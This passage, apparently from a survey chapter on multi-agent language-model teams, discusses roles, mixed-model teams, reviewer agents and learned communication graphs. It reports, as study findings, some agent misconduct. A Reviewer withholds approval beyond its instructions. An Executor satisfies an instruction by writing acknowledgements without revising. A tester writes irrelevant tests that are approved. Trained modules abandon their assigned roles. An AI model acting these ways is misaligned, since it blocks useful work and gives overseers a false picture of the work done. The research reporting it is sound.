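Dylan and colleagues (2026) compared an evolved team of a planner, an executor and a critic with an evolved single agent, holding the total number of model calls fixed. The team did no better, according to *Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026).

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Many Minds*, tried to get the benefit of several roles from one agent without writing any roles into the prompt. Their method, *Mixture of Roles*, changes the model's internal calculations. While a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activation. To find a direction that corresponds to "mathematician", they average the activations for prompts that contain this role and subtract the average for prompts that don't. The difference is a *steering vector* $v$. Adding it to an activation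 $h$ pushes the model towards that role:

$$\tilde h = h+\alpha\,\frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\lVert v\rVert}\,v$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push, and the fraction scales $v$ to the length of $h$.

Mixture of Roles starts from seven such vectors, for roles including a mathematician, a doctor and a sceptic, and adds blends of them. A small network, the *router*, scores the vectors for each question and combines the highest-scoring ones into a weighted sum. The program adds this sum to the activation of the question's last token, halfway through the model's layers, and the model answers in a single turn. Training changes only the vectors and the router, first with example answers and then with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier.

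The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and medicine.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, no role | 65.9% | 69.7% |
| One agent, role in the prompt (average of seven roles) | 66.6% | 69.8% |
| Mixture of Roles | 69.3% | 71.5% |
| Debate | 68.6% | 71.6% |
| AgentVerse, the best team | 69.3% | 72.4% |

Written roles again made little difference, while Mixture of Roles roughly matched the teams with about a twentieth of their tokens. By the rule for unequal budgets, this counts against the teams. But Mixture of Roles was trained on questions with known answers, and the teams had no training. A control method that trains a prompt without any roles reached 68.0% with Llama, achieving more than half of the gain from Mixture of Roles, although it hardly helped Qwen. Training can also change the vectors, so the one called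 "doctor" may no longer have much to do with medicine. The experiment shows that adding trained vectors to one model can roughly match these teams with far fewer tokens, but it is weaker evidence that roles are the reason.

### Why different models might make different mistakes

Copies of one model have the same training, so they share the same gaps and errors. Drawing several answers from the model varies the wording and can fix a slip in arithmetic, but it doesn't correct a fact that the model has wrong. Another company's model was trained on different data with different methods, so it may have that fact right.

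If a model answers 70% of questions correctly and always gets the same 30% wrong, three copies that vote are still right 70% of the time. Three different models that each get 70% right, with unrelated errors, reach a correct majority 78% of the time. Real models fall somewhere in between, as Bertalanič and Fortuna found when they ran debates among thirty agents. They calculated an effective sample size for each team, using the formula from the first section. On a hard selection of MMLU, a general-knowledge test, thirty copies of one model were equivalent to 1.12 independent agents, and thirty agents on a mixture of models were equivalent to 1.34. On hard arithmetic problems, the figures were 1.79 and 2.25. Agents whose models came from the same family agreed with each other more than agents from different families. Mixing models reduced this agreement, but the effective sample sizes stayed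 small, partly because the agents had read each other's answers.

*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared giving agents different models with giving them different personas (descriptions such as "You are a careful logician"), at equal numbers of calls. The experiments used three small open models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B), seven benchmarks and teams of 2 to 16 agents. The table shows the best average accuracy reached at any team size.

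| Team | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, no personas | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| Same model, different personas | 66.0% | 66.1% |
| Different models, no personas | 71.5% | 71.3% |
| Different models and personas | 76.9% | 77.4% |

With one model, personas added about half a point. Using different models added about 6 points, and giving those models personas added another 5 or 6. That second gain is surprising given the tiny effect of personas with a single model, and the paper doesn't give a clear reason for it.

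The study also shows that personas can make agents' outputs more varied while barely improving accuracy. Yang, Qu and colleagues turn each output into a vector, with similar vectors for similar meanings, and calculate how many distinct directions the vectors cover. The result, $K^*$, is 1 if all outputs are the same and 2 if two outputs have nothing in common. For two outputs with a similarity of 0.9, it is 1.22. On ARC, a set of school science questions (not the grid puzzles of the same name), personas raised $K^*$ from 1.20 to 1.35 when agents voted, but accuracy rose by only 0.2 points. Using different models without personas raised $K^*$ only to 1.25, but accuracy rose by 2.5 points. The personas seem to have changed the agents' written reasoning more than which questions they got wrong.

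### Giving each role the model that suits it

A mixed team can give each model the part of the work it does best instead of having the models vote. *X-MAS (2025)* gives a reason to try this, since no model was best at everything in its tests of 25 combinations of subject and function, and small models sometimes beat larger ones.

Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, tested teams whose roles can use different models and compared them at equal cost. A planner writes the steps and an executor carries them out with tools. Each role could use any of four models (GLM-5.1, MiniMax-M2.7, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4), giving 16 pairings, four of which use the same model for both roles. The tasks came from five benchmarks covering tool use, medical records, finance, mathematics and programming.

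The cost of a mixed team rarely equals that of a same-model team, so Jiang and colleagues calculate what a combination of two same-model teams would achieve for the same money. Suppose a cheap team solves 40% of the tasks at 10 cents each, an expensive one solves 60% at 50 cents, and the mixed team costs 20 cents. Sending a quarter of the tasks to the expensive team and the rest to the cheap one also costs 20 cents on average, and solves 45%. If the mixed team solves 52%, its *synergy* is 7 points. In general, for planner $p$ and executor $q$,

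$$w=\frac{\text{cost}(p,q)-\text{cost}(p,p)}{\text{cost}(q,q)-\text{cost}(p,p)},\qquad \text{synergy}=\text{acc}(p,q)-\big[(1-w)\,\text{acc}(p,p)+w\,\text{acc}(q,q)\big]$$

with $w$ kept between 0 and 1.

The largest synergy was 44 points, for GPT-5.4 as planner and MiniMax-M2.7 as executor on the programming tasks. Swapping their roles gave −8.1. The lowest synergy on those tasks was −36, for Claude Opus 4.6 as planner and GLM-5.1 as executor. The largest synergy was 27.8 points for tool use, 16.7 for mathematics and 12.4 for medical records. On the finance tasks, synergy was close to zero for every pair because the four models were about equally good at them.

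These results are the best of many pairings, so luck has probably raised them somewhat. The calculation also favours mixed teams when the cheaper model is the more accurate one. In one test on the tool-use benchmark with three roles, MiniMax-M2.7 in every role solved 72.4% of the tasks at 3 cents per task, and GPT-5.4 in every role solved 68.7% at 13 cents. A mixed team with a cost between those two then only has to beat a combination of the two single-model teams, which is worse than the MiniMax-M2.7 team alone.

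Much of the saving comes from how the planner and executor divide the work. The executor reads all the results from its tools, about 200 times as many tokens as the planner writes, and typically costs six times as much per task as the planner. With Claude Opus 4.6 as planner and the open model Qwen3.5-27B as executor, the pair solved 80.6% of the mathematics problems at a twelfth of the cost of using Opus for both roles.

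To find out which role deserves the better model, Jiang and colleagues replace a weak model with a strong one in each role and average the gain over the two possible orders. This average is a *Shapley value*, an idea from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. On the finance tasks, Qwen3.5-4B was the weak model and Qwen3.5-27B the strong one:

| | Weak executor | Strong executor |
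|---|---|---|
| Weak planner | 28.7% | 60.0% |
| Strong planner | 20.0% | 57.3% |

Upgrading the planner lowers accuracy by 8.7 points with the weak executor and 2.7 with the strong one, an average of 5.7. Upgrading the executor raises it by 31.3 points with the weak planner and 37.3 with the strong one, an average of 34.3. But on the medical records, upgrading the planner adds 29.0 points and upgrading the executor only 3.0.

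A third role, a verifier that criticises the plan before the executor starts, helped when its model was a better planner than the planner's own model. On the tool-use tasks, a team with GLM-5.1 as planner, GPT-5.4 as verifier and MiniMax-M2.7 as executor solved 83.8%, compared with 80.4% for the best team of two. The score fell to 75.3% when GPT-5.4 planned and GLM-5.1 verified. Teams of three that used the same model in every role all scored between 68% and 73%.

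*Dr. MAS* (2026) also gives the verifier the strongest model, in teams trained with reinforcement learning to answer questions by searching. A team with a 7-billion-parameter verifier and two 3-billion-parameter helpers performed almost as well as a team of three 7-billion-parameter models, at 41.8% lower cost.

Jiang and colleagues compared mixed teams with other teams that had the same roles. A single agent with the same budget might do as well as either kind of team, as Tran and Kiela found for same-model teams.

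### Mixed teams against their best member

A vote among several models can be less accurate than the best model alone. If three models are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right only 79% of the time, because the two weaker models can outvote the strong one. The fifteen models that voted on Colombian law, in the first section, did worse than their best member for the same reason.

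Yang, Qu and colleagues' 6-point gain from mixing models doesn't rule this out. Their same-model baseline is the average of three teams, one for each model, so a mixed team can beat it and still lose to the best of the three. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) offers a partial remedy, a program that chooses members that are accurate and rarely fail on the same questions. Its teams consistently beat teams that the researchers chose for accuracy alone, but this doesn't show that they beat the most accurate model by itself.

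In one direct comparison, a strong model did better alone than in a team with a much weaker one. *Evolve Together, Fall into Place* (2026), which studies teams whose agents learn from experience, reports that the strong model scored 28.5 on the benchmark OfficeQA Pro and the weak model 2.7 when each worked alone. The best of several ways of organising a team of the two scored 21.5.

Teams that mix different models may also coordinate less well. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) compares six mixed teams of three with the average score of same-model teams that used the same three models. All six mixed teams scored lower on the tasks that required coordination, by 3.3 points on average, although most scored higher on the basic tasks. Five had overall scores within 0.8 points of the same-model average. Changing the roles in a team of one Gemini and two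 Gemma models didn't bring it up to the same-model average of 11.9. With the Gemini model as the miner, the team scored 8.6.

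## Do agents keep to their roles, and does that help after a mistake?

A role can give an agent a decision to make as well as a task to do. Suppose the checker must approve the parcel-shipping team's total before the team sends it to a billing system, which accepts or rejects it. The checker then controls when the team finds out whether the total was right. Such a *decision right* matters only if the agents keep to their roles.

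In transcripts of real runs, agents seldom break their roles openly. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) had experts read more than 150 transcripts from five systems, including MetaGPT and ChatDev, and sort the failures into 14 kinds. A language model then applied the same categories to 1,642 transcripts. Disobeying a role made up 1.5% of the failures, ignoring another agent's input 1.9%, and checks that missed an error 9.1%. These shares changed between versions of the paper, so only their rough size is meaningful. The labels probably also miss less obvious breaches. If a planner solves the whole problem and hands over the answer, the run may go well, and an annotator looking for the cause of a failure has little reason to mark the breach.

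Cemri and colleagues also tried two fixes on ChatDev. Clearer roles and decision rights improved its results by 9.4%, and an additional verification step improved them by 15.6%, but neither made the system reliable.

### Taking the roles away

In *Beyond Division of Labor*, Yang, Thakur and colleagues measured how agents behave in teams with and without roles. Their team has three agents running on the same model. The Planner breaks a problem into steps and must not state an answer. The Executor works out the solution. The Reviewer criticises it and decides whether the team submits it.

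One pass through the three agents is a cycle, and the team has up to six cycles per problem. If the Reviewer approves an answer, it goes to an evaluator, a language model that has the correct solution. The run ends if the answer is correct. Otherwise, the evaluator returns its verdict and a hint about how to fix the solution, and all three agents see both in the next cycle. If the Reviewer doesn't approve the answer, the team starts another cycle without feedback from the evaluator. If a team never submits an answer, the evaluator grades its last one after the final cycle.

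For the *role-free* team, the researchers kept the three agents, their order, the limit on calls and the evaluator, but gave all three the same short prompt. The prompt tells them they are solving the problem together and asks each for its current best answer and whether the team should continue. The third agent still decides when to submit.

The teams worked on Omni-MATH, a collection of competition math problems, using three open models: Google's gemma-4-31B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Teams using the first two also worked on SciBench, a set of college science problems.

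With roles, the agents mostly divided the work as intended. All three agents each stated their own final answer in 12% of first cycles with gpt-oss and in none with the other two models. Without roles, this happened in at least 85% of first cycles with every model. The Planner changed most, stating an answer in at most 18% of first cycles with roles and in about 90% or more without them. Some of the increase comes directly from the role-free prompt, which asks every agent for an answer.

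Losing the division of labour did not make the first submitted answer less accurate. With or without roles, *first-pass accuracy* was 80.2% for gemma-4 and about 31% for Llama. For gpt-oss it was 71.3% with roles and 76.3% without. Every agent runs on the same model, so a Planner that solves the problem itself is as capable as the Executor, and its extra attempt may even help.

### A Reviewer that withholds approval

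The role-free team recovered from wrong first answers more often than the team with roles in all five combinations of model and benchmark. *Recovery* is the share of problems a team first answers wrongly but still solves by the end. With gemma-4 on Omni-MATH, recovery was 60.9% for the role-free team and 22.2% for the team with roles, which brought final accuracy to 92.1% and 84.6%. The difference was smaller on SciBench and, for gemma-4, not quite significant there in a repeat run.

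Yang, Thakur and colleagues trace this to the Reviewer. The table shows how often each team submitted an answer to a problem it had initially got wrong.

| Model and benchmark | Submissions per problem, with roles | Submissions per problem, without roles | Never submitted, with roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4, Omni-MATH | 1.27 | 3.20 | 84 of 316 |
| gpt-oss, Omni-MATH | 2.10 | 3.53 | 51 of 463 |
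| Llama-3.3, Omni-MATH | 0.32 | 2.71 | 205 of 276 |
| gemma-4, SciBench | 1.95 | 3.62 | 3 of 118 |
| gpt-oss, SciBench | 2.68 | 3.95 | 1 of 124 |

A team that submits less gets fewer verdicts and hints from the evaluator. With Llama on Omni-MATH, the Reviewer approved nothing on three quarters of these problems, so the team got no feedback from the evaluator on them.

The Reviewer's prompt explains only part of this caution. It forbids approval in a cycle that has just received a failing verdict, but that rule accounts for 19% of the refusals with gemma-4 on Omni-MATH. More than half of the refusals came before the team had submitted anything. When the Reviewer was free to approve, it did so 25% of the time, compared with 96% for the third agent in the role-free team. The researchers suggest that an agent told to criticise will look for flaws.

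To test this explanation, they kept every role prompt but submitted the team's answer in every cycle, whatever the Reviewer decided. On 400 Omni-MATH problems with gemma-4, recovery rose from 19.8% to 61.3%, while first-pass accuracy hardly changed. The role-free team recovered 54.9% on the same problems, and a paired test detected no difference between it and the team with forced submission. So the Reviewer's power to hold answers back probably caused most of the gap in this setting, and the other role instructions did little harm.

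A second analysis compared the teams at equal numbers of verdicts by cutting off each role-free run after as many verdicts as the team with roles had received on that problem. Averaged over all five combinations, the team with roles was then ahead by 0.9 points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +3.3. This interval is narrow partly because about half of the 998 pairs had to tie. If the team with roles received only one verdict and it was "wrong", neither team could recover before the cutoff. On the remaining 491 problems, the interval is wider, from −2.9 to +6.5.

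The scoring was also mismatched, because some teams with roles ended a run with the correct answer but had last submitted a wrong one. If these runs count as recoveries, the team with roles has a small but significant lead of 2.9 points. None of the versions gives the role-free team a significant advantage when the number of verdicts is equal.

Deleting the role prompts to test whether roles help can also delete the evaluator's feedback, because the prompts contain the place where its comments appear. In the experiment, gemma-4 recovered only 5.1% of its failed problems when the team had neither roles nor feedback, and it stuck to one answer in 84.5% of them. The team with roles recovered 22.2%, but comparing these two teams doesn't separate the effect of roles from the effect of feedback.

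### Limits of the experiment

The researchers had registered a different main question before collecting data. They asked whether enforcing roles changes accuracy more for some models than for others. To answer this, they built a third team whose messages had to follow fixed formats. The Planner's format has no field for an answer, the Executor receives only the plan and the problem, and the Reviewer can accept the Executor's answer but not write its own.

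No difference between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and only one of the three comparisons included enough problems to detect an effect of plausible size. The later comparison between the role-free team with feedback and the team with roles is exploratory, as is the forced-submission test, which covered one model on one benchmark in a single run.

Enforcement stopped the Planner from stating answers. It also made the Reviewer approve more often, and Llama's recovery rose from 1.4% to 13.9%. But the models sometimes kept breaking the message format, and between 8% and 17% of runs never finished. Final accuracy fell by 2.25 points for gemma-4 and 0.5 for gpt-oss, and rose by 1.75 for Llama. Only the change for gemma-4 was significant. Accuracy rose for all three models when unfinished runs were left out, but the runs that finished are likely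 to be the easier ones.

The most important limitation is that the evaluator knows the correct answer. Extra submissions can only help, because the run stops at the first correct one, before the team can replace it with a wrong one. The hints also come from a model that can see the solution, although at most 2.3% of failing verdicts contained the answer word for word. Few real teams have such feedback. A programming team with thorough tests comes closest, but tests do not provide hints.

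With gemma-4 on Omni-MATH, a single agent with the same cap on calls solved 86.9% of the problems, more than the team with roles, and made fewer than half as many calls to the model. By the rule for unequal budgets, this counts against the team with roles. The role-free team with feedback solved 92.1%, but the single agent's results come from an earlier batch of runs, so the 5-point difference is only suggestive.

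### Does the team act on criticism?

Even if the Reviewer finds a real mistake, the next agent may not act on it. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Precise but Uncoupled* on 4,181 Omni-MATH problems, with gpt-oss-120b in every role. They compared a Planner–Executor–Reviewer team with a group of three equal agents that discuss one shared answer and must all approve it before submission.

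The specialised Reviewer's warnings of an error were correct 86.1% of the time, compared with 64.4% in the discussion group. But correct criticism changed the next answer only 33.6% of the time in the team with roles, compared with 93.5% in the discussion group. This gap is partly due to the rules, since an agent in the discussion can replace a shared answer it rejects, whereas the Executor receives the Reviewer's comment as advice and can keep its answer. The discussion group also solved more problems, 89.2% against 85.2%, but used about 50% more tokens.

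Two changes to the team with roles show how hard this is to fix with instructions. When the Executor had to acknowledge each criticism, the share of correct criticisms that changed its answer fell to 17.5%, and the team's accuracy fell to 82.5%. The Executor could satisfy the instruction by writing an acknowledgement without changing its answer. The other change put the Reviewer's comments directly into the text that the Executor was working from. Accuracy rose to 86.3%, but only 22.7% of correct criticisms changed the answer, which is higher than with compulsory acknowledgement but lower than in the original team. The evidence for placing criticism closer to the solver's work is therefore still weak.

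Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, give an example of ignored criticism from a transcript. A team was building a command-line tool for transferring files. The reviewer asked for support for interrupted transfers and a check on incomplete files. The tester had access to this request but wrote tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, and the next review accepted them as correct. Nobody in the team objected, and the tool still lacked the check.

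Open refusal seems to be much rarer. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists refusal to revise among the rarest labels in 3,211 failed runs. This fits the other findings if agents mostly carry on without comment, as the Executor and the tester did, leaving annotators no refusal to label.

*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models correct their mistakes when the feedback is accurate. It asked 19 models to write texts that meet exact conditions, such as a fixed number of words that includes certain phrases. After each draft, an ordinary program listed every condition that the text still violated, and the model had up to eight revisions. Average success ranged from 17.4% for the small Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 99.0%. In failed runs, models often repeated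 an earlier draft character for character.

Model size alone did not determine success, since Meta's Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 75.8% of the time and the four times larger Qwen3 32B only 56.0%. The quality of the first draft did not determine it either. When Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B started from the same drafts, all written by Gemma, Llama brought 81.2% of them to the right length and Gemma 25.4%. A designer who wants a solver that responds to a reviewer should therefore test that ability separately. The newest models do this almost perfectly on these simple conditions. Mathematical criticism is harder to act on, because the solver has to understand the objection and find another argument. The result therefore doesn't show that stronger models would close the gap in the mathematics teams.

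### When a cautious reviewer is worth having

In the forced-submission test, the team that submitted every cycle solved 364 of the 400 problems, and the team whose Reviewer decided when to submit solved 327. The first team used about 260 more verdicts, or roughly seven for each additional problem solved. That is well worth it if an automatic test gives each verdict in a second. If a specialist needs half an hour for each verdict, an additional solution takes about three and a half hours of the specialist's time, and a reviewer that submits sparingly may be the better choice.

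Caution is also more useful when nobody can tell the team that it has reached the right answer. In Yang, Jiang and colleagues' experiment, the team with roles kept a correct answer 92% of the time when the Reviewer wrongly criticised it, compared with 71% for the discussion group. At the measured rates, 100 warnings from the Reviewer would include 86 correct ones, after which the team would change its answer about 29 times, and 14 false ones, after which it would abandon a correct answer about once. In the discussion group, 100 warnings would include 64 correct ones, after which the group would change its answer about 60 times, and 36 false ones, after which it would abandon a correct answer about 10 times. The discussion group therefore acts on far more correct criticism, but about one in seven of its changes discards a right answer.

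A wrong answer can do more damage than no answer, for example when the team pays invoices or changes software that people are using. With gemma-4 on Omni-MATH, the Reviewer held back 84 of the 316 wrong answers for the entire run. The experiment counts these as missed chances to learn, but a company might be glad that nobody acted on them. To decide whether such a Reviewer is worth using, the company would also need to know how many right answers it held back.

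### Roles that fade during training

There are reasons besides accuracy to want agents to keep to their roles, and training a team for accuracy can weaken those roles. Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026), in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, trained two small teams with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers.

One team of agents answered yes-or-no questions from passages that a search program found, and its reader agent was supposed to rely on the passage. To check this, the researchers swapped in a passage that implied the opposite answer, for instance one that places Mount Diablo in Nevada instead of California. The reader's answer followed the passage 86% of the time before training and 54% afterwards, close to the 51% of a reader that ignores the passage. Accuracy on the normal questions had risen, but the reader had learned to answer from memory.

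In the other team, a strong model split a question into smaller ones for a much weaker model to answer. During training, the share of these smaller questions in which the strong model included the answer rose from 14% to 60%.

Cao and colleagues counter this with a penalty that they call *Role Anchor*. It measures how much the role instructions change the model's choice of each next word $v$, compared with a neutral prompt:

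$$u(v)=\log p(v\mid \text{role prompt})-\log p(v\mid \text{neutral prompt})$$

If a word has a probability of 20% with the role prompt and 10% with the neutral one, $u=\log 2\approx0.69$. If both probabilities are 30% after training, $u=0$, and the role prompt no longer affects that word. The penalty grows as $u$, minus its average over the most likely words, moves away from its value before training. The model can still improve at the task, as long as the role instructions keep shifting its word probabilities in the same direction.

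With this penalty, 86% of the second team's gain in accuracy disappeared, so most of the apparent improvement had come from the strong model doing the weak one's job. The researchers deliberately chose a very weak solver, and teams with stronger solvers may drift less. A user who only wants correct answers to questions like those in the test might prefer the drifted team. But its smaller questions no longer divide the work, so the weak model adds little, and a reader that answers from memory instead of from the documents will be wrong when the documents change.

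## Who should receive whose messages?

A reviewer's criticism can only help an agent that receives it, which depends on the communication graph. Most designs build on four simple graphs:

- In a *chain*, each agent reads only the output of the agent before it.
- In a *star*, one agent, the hub, exchanges messages with all the others, and they never read each other. The centralised teams in Kim and colleagues' study were stars.
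- A *tree* works like the management chart of a company. The hub exchanges messages with a few agents, and each of these exchanges messages with agents further down.
- In a *fully connected* graph, every agent reads every other agent, as in a debate.

Suppose a team has six agents and each message is 500 tokens long. The table shows how many messages the agents read in one round, and how many steps information takes to travel between the two agents furthest apart. The tree has two agents below the hub and a total of three below those two.

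| Graph | Messages per round | Tokens read | Steps to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 30 | 15,000 | 1 |
| Star | 10 | 5,000 | 2 |
| Tree | 10 | 5,000 | 4 |
| Chain | 5 | 2,500 | 5 |

With $N$ agents, the fully connected graph carries $N(N-1)$ messages, the star $2(N-1)$ and the chain $N-1$. For 100 agents, that is 9,900, 198 and 99 messages.

The star saves tokens only because its hub summarises. If the hub forwarded every message in full, each of the six agents would again read what the other five wrote, and the total would be back at 15,000 tokens.

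A sparse graph can also use more tokens than a dense one over a whole task. In the chain above, messages travel one way, so the first agent never receives anything from the last. If the agents send messages in both directions, they read 10 messages, or 5,000 tokens, in each round. Information from one end takes five rounds to reach the other, which brings the total to 25,000 tokens. If every agent also rereads the messages it received in earlier rounds, the total is $5{,}000\times(1+2+3+4+5)=75{,}000$ tokens. The fully connected graph shares everything in a single round, using 15,000 tokens.

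### Learning which links to keep

With six agents, there are 30 possible links and therefore $2^{30}$ graphs, about a billion. Most programs that search for a good graph put the agents in a fixed order and let each one read only earlier agents. This leaves 15 possible links and 32,768 graphs, still far too many to test one by one. The programs therefore learn a probability for each link, and they all pursue some version of the same objective:

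$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb E_{q}\ \mathbb E_{G\sim P_\theta(G\mid q)}\big[\,r(G,q)\,\big]$$

Here $q$ is a training question, $G$ is a graph drawn from the current probabilities, and $\theta$ stands for the numbers that the program adjusts. The reward $r$ is 1 if the team answers correctly with that graph and 0 otherwise. Some methods also reward small graphs.

*Reward-Guided Autoregressive Graph Generation for Efficient Multi-Agent Communication Topology Design* (Suwannapichat, Changaival and colleagues, 2026) traces how these methods developed. The earlier ones start from a template, such as a fully connected graph, and remove parts of it. *AgentPrune* removes links whose messages appear redundant, and *AgentDropout* removes whole agents that contribute little. Removing an agent saves more tokens, because that agent no longer writes anything. Neither method can build a structure that the template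 doesn't contain.

*G-Designer* produces a new graph for each question. A small neural network compresses a template graph, the agents' role descriptions and the question into a few numbers, and a second network turns those into a probability for every link, with a penalty for having many links. *ARG-Designer* builds the graph one agent at a time, without a template. For each new agent, it draws a role and decides which earlier agents' messages the new agent should read, until it draws a signal to stop. For a parcel-shipping question, it might draw a planner, then a solver that reads the planner's messages, then a checker that reads only the solver's, and then stop.

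ARG-Designer learns by imitation. A program tries many graphs on the training questions and keeps those that led to a correct answer, and the generator learns to make such graphs more likely. Large graphs that led to a correct answer count as much as small ones, so the training does little to favor small graphs. *RGA-Designer*, by Suwannapichat and colleagues, addresses this with a reward that has three parts: 0.6 for a correct answer, up to 0.3 for using few agents and up to 0.1 for using few links. If the team may have at most four agents, a chain of three that answers correctly gets 0.8, and a fully connected team of four that answers correctly gets 0.6. A wrong answer never gets more than 0.4, so a smaller team doesn't increase the reward if it makes the answer wrong.

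### Why one attempt teaches so little

The simplest way to learn from rewards is to draw one graph, run the team, and raise the probability of every link in the graph if the answer was right. Cang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-GRPO*, point out two problems. First, every link in the graph gets the same reward, even if only some links helped. Second, if a question is easy, almost any graph leads to a correct answer, so the program reinforces useless links along with useful ones. If it is very hard, every graph fails and the program learns nothing. Easy questions are common. When Suwannapichat and colleagues collected pairs of graphs to compare, both graphs had solved the question in 80% to 90% of the pairs.

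Graph-GRPO applies group relative policy optimisation, which an earlier section described, to single links. For each question the program draws 16 graphs and runs the team with each. It then gives the link from agent $i$ to agent $j$ a score $S_{ij}$, the share of correct answers among the graphs that contained that link, and compares it with the other links:

$$A_{ij}=\frac{S_{ij}-\mu}{\sigma}$$

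where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores. Training makes links with a positive $A_{ij}$ more likely and links with a negative one less likely.

Suppose the parcel-shipping team draws only four graphs:

| Links in the graph | Answer |
|---|---|
| planner→solver, solver→checker | right |
| planner→checker, solver→checker | right |
| planner→solver, planner→checker | wrong |
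| planner→solver | wrong |

The link from solver to checker appears in two graphs, both successful, so it scores 1. The link from planner to checker scores 1/2, and the link from planner to solver 1/3. Subtracting the mean (0.61) and dividing by the standard deviation (0.28) gives the three links values of 1.37, −0.39 and −0.98. A program that had drawn only the first graph would have rewarded the link from planner to solver as much as the link from solver to checker.

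The example also shows a weakness. Planner→solver gets the lowest value, but it may be useful. It appeared in two graphs that lacked the one link the team needed, and the score doesn't separate harmful links from harmless ones that appear in failing graphs. Using sixteen graphs reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Like GRPO in general, the method also learns nothing from questions that every graph solves or every graph fails. On easy questions, this prevents the program from reinforcing useless links, but because the reward doesn't include cost, the program isn't trained to remove them either.

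Cang and colleagues tested whether scoring individual links helps. When they gave all links in a graph the same value, average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 92.5% to 90.7%.

### Accuracy and tokens

Suwannapichat and colleagues ran five of these methods on the same small model, Qwen3-4B, ten times each. The table shows averages over six benchmarks: four collections of mathematical word problems, the general-knowledge test MMLU and the programming benchmark HumanEval.

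| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One call | 82.0% | 247 |
| G-Designer | 83.9% | 6,529 |
| AgentPrune | 87.6% | 5,899 |
| AgentDropout | 87.7% | 5,731 |
| ARG-Designer | 87.6% | 3,815 |
| RGA-Designer | 87.8% | 3,032 |

The methods differ in token use but not in accuracy, except that G-Designer scored 11 points below a single call on MMLU. RGA-Designer used 20.5% fewer tokens than ARG-Designer, but 12 times as many as a single call. The experiment did not compare it with a vote among 12 independent answers.

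Two other papers do include a vote. *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used the larger Qwen3-8B on the same six benchmarks. Self-consistency averaged 88.8%, and the graphs from four learned methods averaged between 88.0% and 89.6%. The best of the four therefore beat self-consistency by less than one percentage point.

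Li and colleagues then looked for links that these learned graphs didn't need. For each link, they blocked its messages, ran the team again and recorded whether the answer got worse or varied more between runs. They trained a small network on this data to predict which links and agents a team can do without. Removing those reduced token use by 20% to 26% and raised average accuracy by 0.4 to 1.1 points. Removing links at random usually lowered accuracy. So the learned graphs contain links that matter, but training had also left in many that the team didn't need.

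Graph-GRPO averaged 92.5% on the six benchmarks with GPT-3.5-Turbo, compared with 91.4% for the best earlier method, 87.5% for debate and 83.9% for self-consistency. Cang and colleagues ran only their own system and copied the other scores from an earlier paper, so the one-point lead could come from small differences in set-up. The self-consistency score on GSM8K also looks suspiciously low. It was 81.6%, five points below a single step-by-step answer, although voting over several answers normally helps a model that is usually right. Some of the copied scores are still informative. A random graph averaged 85.3%, more than a chain (84.5%), a tree (83.4%) or a fully connected graph (82.2%).

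### Is a short list of graphs enough?

If a random graph does as well as a chain or a tree, designing a new graph for every question may be unnecessary. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Codebook Agent* that choosing from a short list is enough. They ran teams on 50 training questions per benchmark with six graphs: fully connected, chain, star and three random ones. A neural network then compressed the graphs that had led to correct answers into a list of up to 16 entries. For a new question, a small network picks up to five promising entries, and another predicts how accurate and how expensive each would be. The team uses the entry with the best balance of the two.

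The network used at most six entries in the list, whether the list had room for 8 or 64. Yu and colleagues conclude that only about six graphs are useful, but their training data contained only six graphs, so the network could hardly have needed more entries.

Their comparison with fixed graphs is better evidence. They tested seven combinations of team and benchmark, and in each, the best of the three standard graphs was at most 1.4 points behind the best program-generated graph. On the competition problems of MATH, the fully connected graph beat all the generated ones. But the best fixed graph was the star on HumanEval and the chain on MMLU, and a bad choice lowered the score by up to 4.3 points. The comparison slightly favours fixed graphs, because the best of the three is only known after the test. Still, a designer could probably get most of the benefit of the learned methods by trying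 three graphs on a few dozen questions.

With GPT-4o mini, Codebook Agent averaged 84.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 83.0% for the best earlier method and 78.9% for self-consistency. Each figure comes from one run. On HumanEval, its lead over the next best methods (78.1% against 77.5%) is a single problem.

Yu and colleagues also show that the usual ways of ranking graphs can fail. Running the team with every candidate graph would take too much computation, so most programs use a *proxy*, a quick prediction of how well a graph will do. The usual proxy for accuracy is a graph neural network. It represents each agent by a list of numbers computed from its role description, and repeatedly averages each agent's list with those of the agents it is linked to. Many benchmark teams consist of copies of one role, such as four agents that are all called "math solver". Their lists are identical,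 so averaging them gives the same list whichever agents are linked, and the proxy gives every graph the same score.

The problem arises when agents have the same role description. A planner, a solver and a checker have different descriptions even if they all run on GPT-4o mini, so the network can distinguish their graphs. Yu and colleagues extend the argument to networks that add up the lists instead of averaging them, but this seems to be a mistake, because a sum depends on how many agents are linked. Their experiments used a network that averages.

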